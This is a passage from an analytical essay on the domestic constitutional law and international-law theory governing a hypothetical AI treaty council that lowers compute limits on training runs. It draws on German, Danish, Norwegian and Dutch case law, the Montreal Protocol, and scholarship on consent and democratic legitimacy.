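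Niedobitek (2009) doubted that Germany's new parliamentary votes were compatible with the Lisbon Treaty, which already specifies how national parliaments take part. That objection is less persuasive, because the German rules bind only Germany's minister, and EU states are generally free to decide how they instruct their ministers.

The Court's tests are also vague. Since 2010 it has required an ultra vires breach to be manifest and structurally significant. Yet in the bond case the German judges found a manifest breach in reasoning that the EU's highest court considered sound. When senior judges disagree about whether an error is obvious, governments and companies cannot easily predict the next ruling. The standards have also changed, and Nees (2022) writes that recent decisions had considerably altered the Court's powers of review.

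The Court's defenders answer that elections lose their point if elected representatives can give away the power to decide. The Court made this argument itself in its Lisbon judgment, and added that Germany may exceptionally disregard a treaty rule when it has no other way to protect fundamental constitutional principles. It noted that the European Court of Justice had taken a similar view of UN sanctions in its 2008 *Kadi* judgment.

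Defenders can point out that the Court let the missiles, the Maastricht and Lisbon treaties, NATO's new strategy and CETA's provisional application go ahead. When it did intervene, Germany usually met its demands within months by passing a better statute or holding a proper vote. Those votes may not give citizens much control, because a majority in the Bundestag normally supports the government whose decision it is reviewing, but they at least force the government to defend the decision in public. Opposition groups can also go to the Court to defend parliament's rights when the majority does not want to.

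### Lowering the AI limit under German law

Suppose Germany joins the AI treaty, and the council then lowers the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. The Court has never ruled on a treaty like this, but its cases suggest when the Bundestag would have to act first.

| Change | Likely position in Germany |
|---|---|
| From 10^24 to 10^23, where the treaty allows limits between 10^22 and 10^24 to offset gains in efficiency | Within the approved programme |
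| The same change, where the treaty sets no range or purpose | Doubtful, because the original approval may have been a blanket authorisation |
| From 10^23 to 10^21, below the treaty's range | New statute |
| From limiting the training of models to limiting their use | New statute |
| From consensus to majority voting in the council | New statute, unless the treaty clearly defines which decisions the majority could take |

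If the council's decisions bind only Germany as a state, the best guides are articles 59(2) and 24(2) and the NATO case, which would leave the government considerable freedom. If the decisions instead apply directly to companies, the council exercises sovereign powers inside Germany, and judges would probably demand the same precision as in the EU cases. The patent court ruling suggests that such a treaty might also need two-thirds majorities, particularly if it is closely linked to EU law.

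The EU might also join the treaty, since it already regulates AI. Other EU countries could then outvote Germany on the EU's position, even if the treaty's council decided by consensus. Copying the CETA solution would give Germany a veto over that position, but it would also give one to each of the other 26 members. In October 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia held up the signing of CETA by withholding its consent, so a single regional parliament might be able to delay a change to a limit that had to be lowered quickly.

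Parliamentary approval can also be slow. Germany published its statute on the WHO amendments almost 20 months after the WHO's members adopted them. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given result falls to about a twentieth in that time. The Lisbon judgment offers a quicker model, because it matches the form of approval to how predictable the change is. The statute approving an AI treaty could let the government accept any limit within a stated range, but require a Bundestag vote within 30 days for a limit below that range and a new statute for any new subject.

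A German company planning a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would still need to know when the new limit applied to it. Parliament could authorise a ministry to put each new limit into force by regulation, as it has done for changes to treaty rules on pollution from ships. Under article 80 of the Basic Law, the authorising statute must specify the content, purpose and scope of that power.

A law that threatened AI developers with prison would need more careful drafting. In 2016 the Court struck down a penalty in a beef labelling law because it let a ministry choose which breaches of EU rules were crimes. In 2020 it upheld a similar provision in a food law in which parliament had described the offences more fully. An AI law would therefore be safer if parliament defined the offence itself and let the ministry update only the numerical limit, within a fixed range.

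## Constitutional clauses and the force of treaty decisions in other countries

Many other countries let parliament approve an international body's future decisions in advance. Their constitutions require different majorities for this, and their laws differ on what happens when the body later uses its power.

| Country and clause | What it allows | Majority required | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
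| Netherlands, articles 91 to 93 | A treaty may give lawmaking, executive and judicial powers to international institutions | Simple majority in both chambers, or two-thirds if the treaty conflicts with the constitution | None that courts enforce |
| Denmark, section 20 | A statute may transfer state powers to international authorities | Five-sixths of all members of parliament, or a simple majority and a referendum | The statute must specify the extent of the powers |
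| Norway, article 115 | An organisation that Norway belongs to, or will join, may exercise state powers | Three-quarters, with two-thirds of members present | Specified fields only, and no power to change the constitution |
| Austria, article 9(2) | A statute or treaty may transfer particular sovereign powers to other states or intergovernmental bodies | Simple majority in the National Council, the elected chamber | Particular powers only |
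| Poland, article 90 | A treaty may delegate powers of state bodies in certain matters | Two-thirds in both chambers, or a referendum | Certain matters only |
| Italy, article 11 | Italy may accept limits on sovereignty that serve peace and justice among nations | Simple majority for an ordinary statute | Equal terms with other states |

A clause that requires a supermajority protects a minority only if the government has to use it. Norway has used article 115 only twice, for the 1992 agreement that brought it into the EU's single market and for financial supervision in 2016. The Dutch two-thirds rule applies only when a treaty conflicts with a specific article of the constitution. Besselink and Claes, two professors of constitutional law, note that the Dutch parliament had never used the rule for an EU treaty. Italy joined the forerunners of the EU by ordinary statute. Its Constitutional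 Court accepted this in 1973 but reserved the right to protect the constitution's fundamental principles.

### How precisely Denmark must specify powers

Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992 but approved it in May 1993, after the other member states had granted Denmark several exemptions. The day before the second vote, twelve Danes sued Prime Minister Poul Nyrup Rasmussen (Thomas 1998, *Das Maastricht-Urteil des dänischen Obersten Gerichtshofs vom 6. April 1998*).

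The plaintiffs mainly challenged article 235 of the European Community treaty, an earlier version of the flexibility clause that the German judges examined in the Lisbon case. European Sources Online's *Danish court set to rule on Maastricht* reports that they objected to "hidden" transfers of sovereignty, because the Community had used the article to make policy on the environment, health and culture. They argued that nobody could tell how much power Denmark had given up, although section 20 allows transfers only "to a certain specified extent".

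In *Carlsen v. Rasmussen* (1998), the Danish Supreme Court upheld the treaty. It ruled that section 20 requires the statute to define the subjects and kinds of power it transfers clearly enough for people to assess how much sovereignty Denmark is giving up. The statute may describe the subjects in broad categories, refer to a treaty for the details and leave room for interpretation. It may also transfer a great deal of power, because "specified" does not mean small. But it may not let an international organisation decide the extent of its own powers.

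The judges accepted article 235 partly because its use required unanimity. The Danish government could block any measure that went beyond the approved powers, and the judges held that it had a duty not to vote for such a measure. A treaty council that decides by majority would lack this safeguard.

The plaintiffs also argued that such a large transfer violated the principle of democracy. The court replied that every transfer of lawmaking power intrudes on Danish democracy to some degree, and that section 20's strict voting requirements already took account of this.

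Danish judges also kept the power to refuse to apply a European act that clearly exceeds the authority Denmark transferred, even if the EU's court has upheld it. They used similar reasoning in 2016 in a dispute between a company and a former employee's estate. They refused to let an unwritten EU principle against age discrimination override a Danish statute, because they found that the Danish law on EU membership did not give the principle that force.

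The Danish Supreme Court was less strict about voting rules than the German judges, who had insisted that parliament approve further moves to majority voting. The Danish parliament had approved the Lisbon Treaty by a simple majority in 2008, although the treaty replaced unanimity with majority voting in many fields. Thirty citizens argued that this loss of influence required the section 20 procedure. The Supreme Court of Denmark (2013) disagreed, holding that section 20 concerns which powers Denmark transfers and to whom, not how the organisation makes decisions. Unless the original Danish statute had set conditions of its own, only a change so fundamental that the organisation "assumes a new identity" would require a new vote under section 20.

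The Copenhagen Post's opinion column *Cheated out of our sovereignty* (2013) complained that people might have voted differently in earlier referendums if they had known that a simple majority in parliament could give up Denmark's veto. The court answered that a parliamentary committee had said in 1972, before Denmark joined, that the Community's institutions were still developing. The court's reading of the statute is reasonable, but few voters can have read the committee's report.

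### Norway's exception for limited transfers

Norway's three-quarters rule applies only to decisions that bind people or companies inside Norway without a further Norwegian decision. If a decision binds only the Norwegian state, parliament can normally approve the arrangement by a simple majority under article 26. Successive governments and parliaments have also used article 26 for transfers of power "of limited significance", even when the international body's decisions bind companies directly.

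Nei til EU, a Norwegian group that campaigns against EU membership, objects to this exception. Its article *Railway package could derail the EEA Agreement* argues that only article 115 directly addresses transfers of sovereignty, and that it requires a three-quarters majority. Parliament asked the Supreme Court whether a simple majority could approve rules that let an EU agency make some decisions about train companies and rolling stock. The Supreme Court of Norway (2021) unanimously held that it could, because long parliamentary practice had made the exception part of constitutional law and this transfer was not "radical".

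The judges added that article 115 could not apply because Norway does not belong to the EU. Without the exception, Norway would have needed a constitutional amendment. The three-quarters rule therefore does not cover bodies that Norway has not joined, although Norway usually has less influence over them. To compensate, the court applies a stricter test of limited significance to these bodies.

Nei til EU brought a second challenge over EU energy rules. Parliament had approved the rules in March 2018 after voting 72 to 24 against using the three-quarters procedure. They let the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which supervises Norway's single-market obligations, settle certain disputes between national energy regulators about cross-border cables. The authority sends its decision to the Norwegian regulator, which must carry it out and cannot take orders from the government. The authority can also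 fine companies up to 1 percent of annual turnover for withholding information.

In *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023), the Supreme Court of Norway ruled unanimously for the government. The judges considered the nature and scope of the powers, the interests at stake, Norway's part in the decisions and its ability to correct bad results. They had no doubt that the transfer was limited, because the authority could not set electricity prices or order new cables, and it could usually act only if the national regulators failed to agree or jointly asked it to decide.

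Nei til EU also argued that parliament should consider earlier transfers together with the new one, since many small transfers can add up to a large one. The court held that parliament has no duty to do so, partly because it is hard to say which transfers belong together or how far back to look, but it left open the possibility of exceptions. This makes the law more predictable but weakens protection against gradual change. If an AI council first gained power over reporting, then over licences and finally over training limits, a Norwegian government could present each step as a limited transfer and so avoid ever needing a three-quarters majority.

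### Decisions that no parliament has ratified

The Netherlands gives treaty bodies' decisions the strongest domestic effect. Under article 93 of its constitution, decisions of international institutions whose content can bind everyone become binding once the government has published them, and under article 94 they override conflicting Dutch law. The Dutch constitution thus expressly allows a treaty body's decision to have such force, a possibility the American court in the methyl bromide case avoided considering. Dutch courts also may not strike down a treaty or statute as unconstitutional, and Besselink and Claes found that none had claimed the power to review EU acts as ultra vires.

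The wording of the decision still matters, because Dutch courts apply only self-executing rules directly. An order that governments ban training runs above 10^23 FLOP would bind the Dutch state, but probably not a Dutch company. A rule that nobody may carry out such a run might bind the company. Van Dijk and Tahzib (1991), in *The Parliamentary Participation in the Treaty-Making Process of the Netherlands*, quote the legal scholar Henry Schermers as saying that Dutch negotiators sometimes find this a burden. They know that somebody may rely on the text in court, whereas their foreign colleagues can accept obligations that never become law at home.

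Poland's constitution gives similar force to an organisation's rules if the treaty that created the organisation provides for it. Under Austria's constitution, if a treaty provides a simplified procedure for changing it, later changes do not need the National Council's approval unless the council reserved the right to approve them.

In the United Kingdom, a treaty body's decision, like a treaty, needs legislation to have domestic force, but Parliament might never examine the decision itself. The 21-day procedure for new treaties in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 does not cover decisions made under a treaty unless they amend or replace the treaty. Even an amendment is exempt if it takes effect without ratification, because the act restricts only ratification.

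British shipping law goes further, because since 2015 the Merchant Shipping Act has allowed ministers to make regulations that refer to international rules as amended from time to time. When the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, changes a pollution rule covered by such a regulation, British law changes too, without a vote in Parliament. The government can still object within the organisation before the change takes effect.

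Canada has allowed this kind of automatic updating in federal regulations generally since 2015. It forbids punishing companies for breaking an incorporated rule they could not have obtained. Australian federal regulations, by contrast, may not incorporate outside documents as they change over time unless a statute permits it.

South Africa's constitution does not mention decisions of treaty bodies, but section 231 covers agreements that are technical or need no ratification. Such agreements bind the country without parliament's approval, although the government must present them to both houses within a reasonable time. An agreement normally becomes domestic law only through a statute. Self-executing provisions are the exception, and they apply directly if parliament has approved the agreement and they don't conflict with the constitution or a statute. A company could therefore argue that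 a limit parliament had never approved did not bind it. Article 217 of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's constitution allows the country to give up sovereignty, but only to promote African unity, which a worldwide AI treaty would not obviously do.

### The lower AI limit in three countries

Suppose the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have joined the AI treaty, and its council lowers the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. A company in each country is planning a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

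In the Netherlands, both chambers of parliament would have approved the treaty when the country joined, by a simple majority unless the treaty conflicted with the constitution. They would not need to vote again on a new limit that was within the council's powers. The government could publish the council's decision within days, and if the decision was self-executing, the company would have to cancel its run once the limit took effect. Prosecutors could bring charges for a breach only if a Dutch statute made it an offence.

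Norway's parliament would have needed a three-quarters majority to approve the treaty if the council's decisions bound companies directly and the transfer of powers was more than limited. That is 127 votes with all 169 members present. A simple majority would have been enough if the decisions bound only the state, but a Norwegian regulator would then have to apply the lower limit to the company. This might take months, judging by the only decision that the EFTA Surveillance Authority had made under the energy rules by the time of the 2023 judgment. The authority issued it on 24 April 2023, and the Norwegian regulator followed with its own order on 18 August, almost four months later. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given result would fall by more than two-fifths in that time.

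The British government could have ratified the treaty without a vote in Parliament, but it would have needed an act, passed by simple majorities in both houses, to bind companies. If the act refers to the treaty's limit as amended from time to time, companies must comply with a new limit on the day it changes, without any action by Parliament or the government. If the act instead lets a minister set the limit by regulation, the minister normally presents the regulation to Parliament at least 21 days before it takes effect. Depending on the act, either house can reject the regulation or both must approve it.

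A change outside the council's powers would take much longer. The joint committee that runs Norway's single-market agreement adopted the energy rules in May 2017, and Norway's parliament approved them ten months later. They did not take effect until October 2019, 29 months after the committee's decision, once Iceland had also approved them.

### What approval in advance leaves unsettled

Requiring a large parliamentary majority or a referendum before transferring power to an international body answers the objection that the public was not consulted. Denmark held a referendum even on joining a specialised court, the Unified Patent Court. The government could not get the support of five-sixths of parliament, so it put the question to voters in May 2014, fifteen months after signing the treaty, and 62.5 percent voted in favour. After such a vote, opponents of a particular ruling can't fairly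 claim that politicians transferred the power without the public's knowledge.

Advance approval is less convincing as consent to any particular limit. The Danish and Norwegian tests concern the subject and the kind of power transferred, and neither requires parliament to state how far a limit may move. A statute that transferred the power to set limits on AI training might well be specific enough for the Danish judges, but it would allow a limit of 10^18 FLOP, which a good home computer can reach within a day, as well as one of 10^23. Voters who approved the treaty believing it affected only the largest developers would have legally consented to both limits, but they would hardly have consented in any other sense.

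Governments can also avoid needing the highest majorities by designing the treaty differently. If the council's decisions go to a national regulator instead of to companies, Norway may need only a simple majority, even though the companies face the same limit. The size of the majority therefore doesn't reliably show how much control a country is giving up.

With a clause like Austria's, parliament could require its own vote on any limit outside a stated range, as Congress or the Bundestag might. It could also make its approval expire after five years unless renewed. Newer voters would then have a say, but the treaty's other parties could not be sure the country would accept limits set after the five years.

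## The case for binding changes without every state's agreement

A veto protects a state from limits it has not chosen, but defenders of majority decisions point out that it can also let one government prolong harm that other states never agreed to suffer. They want a treaty body to be able to bind a state that votes against a change, at least where the state accepted that procedure when it joined the treaty.

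### How one refusal can block a common gain

The law professor Andrew Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, compares two standards for judging a new rule. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement requires only that the winners gain more than the losers lose. Because a state can refuse any rule that would hurt it, the changes that international law permits are mostly Pareto improvements. Guzman calls this the "consent problem".

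Suppose a lower pollution limit would be worth 10 units to each of nine countries and would cost a tenth country 30. The group would gain 60, but the tenth country would refuse. The others could pay it 30 and still gain, but each of the nine would like the rest to pay, and the tenth could hold out for almost 90.

Such bargains get harder as more states take part. Guzman notes that 23 states negotiated the first postwar trade agreement. When he wrote, the World Trade Organization had 153 members and had been negotiating since 2001 without reaching a deal.

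Other states free-ride, enjoying the benefits of an agreement without sharing its burdens. Guzman's main example is fishing on the high seas. A country keeps all the fish it catches but shares the damage to the stock with everyone else, so it does best if only the others cut back. Majority voting is a partial remedy, because it can bind a free rider that has joined the treaty but not one that hasn't.

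### Who bears the cost of the old limit

When governments need unanimity but cannot agree, the existing rule stays in force, which favours whoever benefits from it. A country harmed by its neighbour's pollution, for example, never agreed to that pollution. Guzman adds that most people would think it undemocratic to require unanimity for national laws. The comparison is only partly fair, because a parliament answers to a single electorate, unlike a treaty council.

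This argument is especially strong for AI. If a treaty sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP and efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run at that limit two years later will produce a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP when the treaty took effect. A state that joined to prevent such models has lost the protection it ratified, and any one state can veto the change needed to restore it.

A veto also doesn't stop powerful states from acting outside the treaty. In "The Decay of Consent" (2014), the legal scholar Nico Krisch argued that formal treaty law had largely kept its requirement of consent, while governments increasingly dealt with global problems through informal groups and unilateral measures, where the strongest states have more influence. Countries that buy AI chips, for example, have no vote on American export controls. A small country that insists on a treaty veto may therefore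 have less say than it would under majority voting.

### Whether joining counts as agreeing

Defenders also argue that a state has accepted majority changes if it ratified the clause that allows them. Laurence Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2007) supports such changes in some fields but rejects this argument for them. Helfer calls a rule nonconsensual if it binds a state that has not positively accepted that rule, even if the state accepted the procedure for making it. He cites the German jurist Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction".

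Helfer's main reason is that no world police force exists, so a government that dislikes a new obligation can often break it. Its earlier approval of the procedure does not make the obligation any less burdensome. Binding states without their agreement reduces what he calls the participation deficit, the number of states that contribute to a problem but have no duty to help solve it, but it may also increase the compliance deficit because more states break the rules.

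Helfer argues that whether states can be bound effectively without their agreement depends on what they gain by cheating. In game theory's stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and each would rather do that than catch a hare alone. They give up on the stag only if they doubt that the others will cooperate, so a binding rule can help by reassuring them. Helfer thinks preventing terrorism is roughly like this, which helps explain why Security Council resolutions on it can be effective. Protecting the global environment is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by cheating whatever the others do. A vote does not remove that temptation, so the treaty also needs rewards, pressure or penalties.

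If governments mainly fear that somebody will build a dangerous AI system, they have good reason to comply with a limit as long as others do. But they will be tempted to cheat if they mainly want to build the most capable system first. Governments probably have both motives, so a majority decision to lower the limit would achieve little without inspections.

Guzman is less troubled by imperfect compliance. He notes that everyone would obey a law requiring people to breathe, but it would achieve nothing, while the ban on war crimes is worthwhile even if it prevents only some of them. This argument is weaker for a cap on AI training, because one violation might cause the harm the treaty was meant to prevent.

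He also stops short of recommending binding majority votes, and instead wants states to give more weight to soft law, the non-binding standards that international organisations and tribunals produce. Opinio Juris' *Andrew Guzman on the Problem of Consent in International Law* (2011), which summarises an earlier version of his argument, reports that he considered international organisations the most promising remedy, partly because they make it easier for states to reach agreement.

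Jutta Brunnée's *The Sources of International Environmental Law* (2016) offers some support for binding changes without every state's agreement. She reports that conferences of the parties to environmental treaties adopt many detailed decisions that are formally non-binding, and that the parties routinely carry them out. In her view, a rule has legal authority when it rests on shared understandings, when it is clear, stable and possible to obey, and when officials keep applying it; formal consent alone is not enough. The parties to the 1992 climate convention, which set the goal of avoiding dangerous climate change, needed 23 years to agree on what that meant in degrees.

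Brunnée's account suggests that a majority vote cannot make up for deep disagreement about a treaty's purpose. But *International Environmental Law and Climate Change* also attributes the slow progress on climate to procedural rules on consent, entry into force and amendment, which made it harder to build long-term commitments for all states.

### The record of the Montreal Protocol

Treaties rarely let a majority bind every party without either ratification or an opt-out. Bernhard Boockmann and Paul Thurner, whom Helfer cites, studied 400 environmental agreements and related texts and found that treaties typically combine majority voting with a ratification requirement. The best-known exception is article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, which lets the parties adjust the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls. They must try to reach consensus but may vote as a last resort, under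 a formula that requires support from both developed and developing countries.

The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. At four of those meetings they also adopted amendments, mostly to add chemicals or trade rules, so the two procedures can be compared directly. Dates in the second column apply to developed countries unless otherwise noted.

| Meeting | Main adjustments | Adjustments took effect | Amendment from the same meeting took effect |
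|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosols: a 50 percent cut by 1998 became a full phase-out by 2000 | March 1991 | August 1992 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | CFC phase-out moved from 2000 to 1996, and halons, used in fire extinguishers, from 2000 to 1994 | September 1993 | June 1994 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | Methyl bromide phase-out set for 2010 | August 1996 | No amendment |
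| Montreal, September 1997 | Methyl bromide phase-out moved from 2010 to 2005, and set for 2015 in developing countries | June 1998 | November 1999 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | Less production allowed for export to developing countries | July 2000 | February 2002 |
| Montreal, September 2007 | Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), early substitutes for CFCs: main phase-out moved from 2030 to 2020, and from 2040 to 2030 in developing countries | May 2008 | No amendment |
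| Quito, November 2018 | A few more uses allowed for the small remaining supply of HCFCs, such as servicing some fire-fighting equipment | June 2019 | No amendment |

The adjustments took effect within seven to ten months and bound every party. The four amendments took 19 to 27 months and bound only the states that had ratified them. China, for example, did not accept the Beijing Amendment until 2010, more than ten years after the meeting that adopted it.

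This is good evidence that adjustments can update a treaty quickly and for every party. But the speed mattered less than the comparison suggests, because most adjustments changed deadlines that were still years away. A phase-out due in 2020 could have waited two years for ratification. The larger advantage was that no party could keep the old schedule by failing to ratify the new one.

Even the Montreal procedure might be too slow for AI. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting, and the change normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. That adds up to at least a year, during which training efficiency could improve sixfold.

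### Did the power to vote matter?

The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so no majority has yet used article 2(9) to bind states that oppose a change. Helfer noted that such procedures had worked only where parties largely agreed on the need to act, and had not been tested on a fundamental disagreement. Karen Scott similarly argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that innovations in environmental treaties have not departed significantly from the principle of consent.

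Defenders can reply that the possibility of a vote may have produced the consensus. A government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to bargain for a longer deadline or an exemption instead of refusing outright. This is plausible, but the record of adjustments is not enough to confirm it, because the adjustments would also have passed by consensus if everyone had simply agreed. The parties also seem reluctant to outvote one another. When they deadlocked over methyl bromide exemptions in 2003, they arranged another meeting instead of forcing a vote.

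The Montreal record supports removing the need for ratification more strongly than it supports removing each government's veto. A treaty that required consensus but not ratification could have produced the same seven sets of adjustments, provided that no government would have vetoed them.

### How much the parties had agreed to

Adjustments can also be much larger than the name suggests. A legislature that approved the original protocol in 1988 agreed to halve the use of CFCs by 1998. By November 1992, the parties had used adjustments to require developed countries to stop using them almost entirely by 1996. This is strong evidence for critics who say that general consent is weak when the later choice is large.

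Defenders can answer that legislatures could at least see from article 2(9) which chemicals the parties could restrict further, and that every government could object to the new dates. Some treaties give less warning. Institut de Droit International's *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty* (2023) cites a clause in the London Convention, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, that lets the parties consider "any additional action that may be required".

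A state's consent to a specific rule can be thin too. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters argue that traditional international law often rests on "thin state consent". Guzman describes how developing countries accepted strong patent and copyright rules in the 1990s. On one reading, they accepted the rules in exchange for better access to rich countries' markets. On another, they gave in because refusing would have shut them out of the new World Trade Organization. If they gave in for that reason, ratifying each rule separately would not have made their consent much freer.

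The possibility of leaving does not fully answer the critics either. Helfer thinks withdrawal is often unrealistic, because a state would lose the benefits of membership, damage its reputation or face pressure from stronger states. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia and several of its neighbours could not afford to meet the 1996 deadline for CFCs, which the parties had brought forward by four years. Helfer cites the economist Scott Barrett's judgment that leaving would have made them even worse off and that the other parties refused to renegotiate, so breaking the rules may have seemed attractive. Russia missed the deadline and stopped producing CFCs only at the end of 2000, with foreign money to help close its factories.

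The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with states outside it, which makes staying even weaker evidence of consent than if a state that left would lose only the benefits of membership. A defender could say that membership is hard to give up because it is valuable, and that a state which wants the benefits should accept some risk of losing a vote.

### Why ozone was an easier problem

A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Helfer notes that such companies developed affordable substitutes, which gave governments a clear way to tighten the rules. Developing countries received later deadlines and help from a special fund, which has paid out more than $4 billion since 1991. Under those conditions, few governments had a strong reason to resist an adjustment.

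AI shares the first advantage for now, because few developers can afford the largest training runs and few factories make the chips. Each cut in the limit weakens this advantage by bringing more developers under the rule. AI has no equivalent of the substitutes. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but a company that wants the most capable model possible cannot get the same result from a weaker one. The company can look for more efficient training methods, but any it found would give the treaty body a reason to lower the limit again.

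Compensation would also be harder to arrange than under the ozone treaty, where rich countries paid poorer ones to give up chemicals. A lower AI limit would probably hurt the United States and China most, and smaller countries are unlikely to be able to pay them enough to accept it. A share in common safety research or access to approved models might persuade countries with small AI industries, but the United States and China would each need to value the other's restraint more than the models they lost.

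### When a new number looks technical

Article 2(9) covers both a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which scientists can measure, and the schedule of cuts, which governments must choose by weighing costs against benefits. The potential compares the damage a chemical does with that of the same mass of a standard CFC. Changing it can also be expensive. The treaty weights tonnes by their potential and sets each country's limit as a percentage of its own weighted total in a base period. Doubling a chemical's potential would not affect a country that had always used only that chemical, because its base figure would double too. But a country that had switched to the chemical from others in the same group since the base period, and was already at its limit, would have to cut its use.

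For an AI limit too, the treaty body has to estimate how much more efficient training has become, and somebody has to decide how capable a model the parties will allow. If the limit starts at 10^24 FLOP and the body only wants to offset two years of progress, the new limit would be 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP if it estimates that efficiency grows sixfold a year, and 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP if it estimates ninefold. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP could go ahead under the first estimate but not the second, so the experts who choose between them are also deciding whether the company can train its model.

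The case for letting a majority change limits is strongest when a new limit only restores the protection that the parties originally ratified. In that case, a veto would let one state weaken the rule for everyone by withholding its agreement. The case is weaker when the body wants to lower the maximum capability allowed for models, because states that oppose the change are defending the bargain they accepted.

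A treaty could reflect this difference by letting a majority lower the limit enough to offset measured gains in efficiency, and requiring wider agreement for any further tightening. The parties would need to agree on how to measure those gains before they knew what limit the method would produce. Otherwise, a majority that wanted a stricter limit could choose the highest estimate and claim it was only offsetting efficiency gains. Brunnée's tests of legality also suggest giving companies notice and exempting training runs already under way, although a long exemption would encourage companies to start large runs just before each cut.

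## The democratic deficit and the proposal to make international rule-makers accountable

Enough notice lets a company plan for a lower limit, but voters in its country still cannot remove the council members who set it. Critics call this lack of control a democratic deficit, and they need not be sovereigntists. A sovereigntist would reject rule by a world parliament even if everyone could vote for its members, while someone who objects only to the lack of democracy might accept it. A national veto satisfies many sovereigntists but does less to give voters control, because the diplomat who holds it answers to them only through a minister, a cabinet and an election that may be decided by taxes or schools.

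### Why voters have so little control

The American political scientist Robert Dahl (1999), in *Can international organizations be democratic?*, argued that an international organisation is not a democracy and probably cannot become one. Citizens of established democracies struggle to control their own governments' foreign policy, so he saw no reason to expect citizens of many countries to control an international body any better. Real public debate about its decisions would require parties and candidates to compete for international office. Dahl wanted governments to stop calling such bodies democratic and to count the loss of popular control as a disadvantage when they hand over a decision, but he did not want to abolish the bodies.

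The law professor Daniel Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, applied this concern to environmental treaties with opt-outs. Because the executive usually decides whether to object, an opt-out protects governments better than it protects voters. Bodansky also noted that people call international decisions "democratic" when each state has one vote, or when campaign groups can attend the meetings. Neither gives citizens equal influence. India has more than 3,000 times as many people as Iceland, but with one vote per state, the two would have equal voting power.

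Jed Rubenfeld (2003) argued in *The Two World Orders* that the deficit was deliberate. In his account, European elites concluded from fascism that law should restrain voters, and they came to see constitutions as statements of universal principles that experts could write and interpret. Americans, he wrote, continued to see a constitution as law that a people gives itself. Rubenfeld had served on a European committee of jurists that drafted a constitution for Kosovo but had no Kosovar members. When he asked why, his colleagues said they had excluded Kosovars to keep political infighting from slowing the work.

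In *Unilateralism and Constitutionalism*, Rubenfeld (2004) accepts that some kinds of international law are compatible with self-government, but he objects to binding agreements that international bodies administer, interpret and enforce. These would include a treaty whose council can lower an AI limit.

Anne-Marie Slaughter (2005), in *A Dangerous Myth*, called Rubenfeld's contrast between Europe and America superficially appealing but wrong. The German Constitutional Court has defended elections against transfers of power, which supports her by showing that European judges protect voters from international bodies. Rubenfeld's argument is also weaker for AI than for most subjects. He values national democracy because it lets peoples take different paths, even "to go to hell in their own way". But if a dangerous model built in one country could harm people everywhere, voters elsewhere would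 suffer from a choice they had no part in. They could not vote out the government that permitted the model, just as they could not vote out a treaty council.

### The comparison with courts and central banks

In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, Andrew Moravcsik (2004) replied that critics were holding international bodies to an ideal no country meets. Existing democracies deliberately keep many decisions away from voters. They let experts approve medicines because few citizens have time to study the evidence, and they let courts protect minorities because a majority cannot be trusted to bind itself. They also shield some officials from politics so that a small, well-organised industry cannot defeat the interests of a large but inattentive public.

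Moravcsik tested this argument on the European Union. When he wrote, EU spending was capped at about 1.3 percent of the region's economic output, and ordinary laws needed at least 70 percent of the weighted votes of national ministers. He found that EU officials had the most freedom in fields such as central banking and technical regulation, where national governments also insulate decisions from elections. The main exception was the European Central Bank, which was more independent than any national central bank he knew of.

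All three of Moravcsik's reasons for insulation apply to part of an AI council's work. Estimating how quickly training becomes more efficient requires expertise, governments may be tempted to abandon a limit when their own companies take the lead, and a few rich developers would lobby hard. These are good reasons to protect the people who make the estimate from political pressure, but weaker reasons to let them decide how capable a model the world should allow, because that choice depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

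The sovereigntists' point about federal agencies applies to central banks too, since a national parliament can usually rewrite a bank's powers but not a treaty council's. Moravcsik doubted that his favourable verdict on the EU would hold elsewhere, because it depended on member states being democratic, competent and still influential. He also observed that none of the five issues that mattered most to West European voters was mainly an EU responsibility. People may tolerate distant control of subjects they rarely think about, but AI could easily become an election issue.

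### What could justify authority without elections

If treaty bodies cannot be democratic, people need another way to decide which of them deserve obedience. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed one in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They use "legitimate" to mean that an institution has the right to rule, whether or not the public believes it does. People have a reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they think a particular rule is mistaken.

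They rejected the view that the consent of states is enough. A dictatorship has no legitimate authority of its own to pass on, and a weak democracy may join only because staying out would be ruinous. They also rejected global democracy as a requirement, since no worldwide public yet exists that debates common problems and accepts common decisions. Instead, they set out what they called the Complex Standard, which combines several conditions:

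- Democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to the institution.
- The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better.
- Its conduct matches its own procedures and declared goals.
- It gives outsiders the information they need to judge its work and to challenge its goals and the ways it answers for them.

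Buchanan and Keohane argued that an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more fully it meets the conditions on rights, benefits and conduct. They did not treat these conditions as strict requirements, so a flawed institution may still deserve support if the alternative is terrible.

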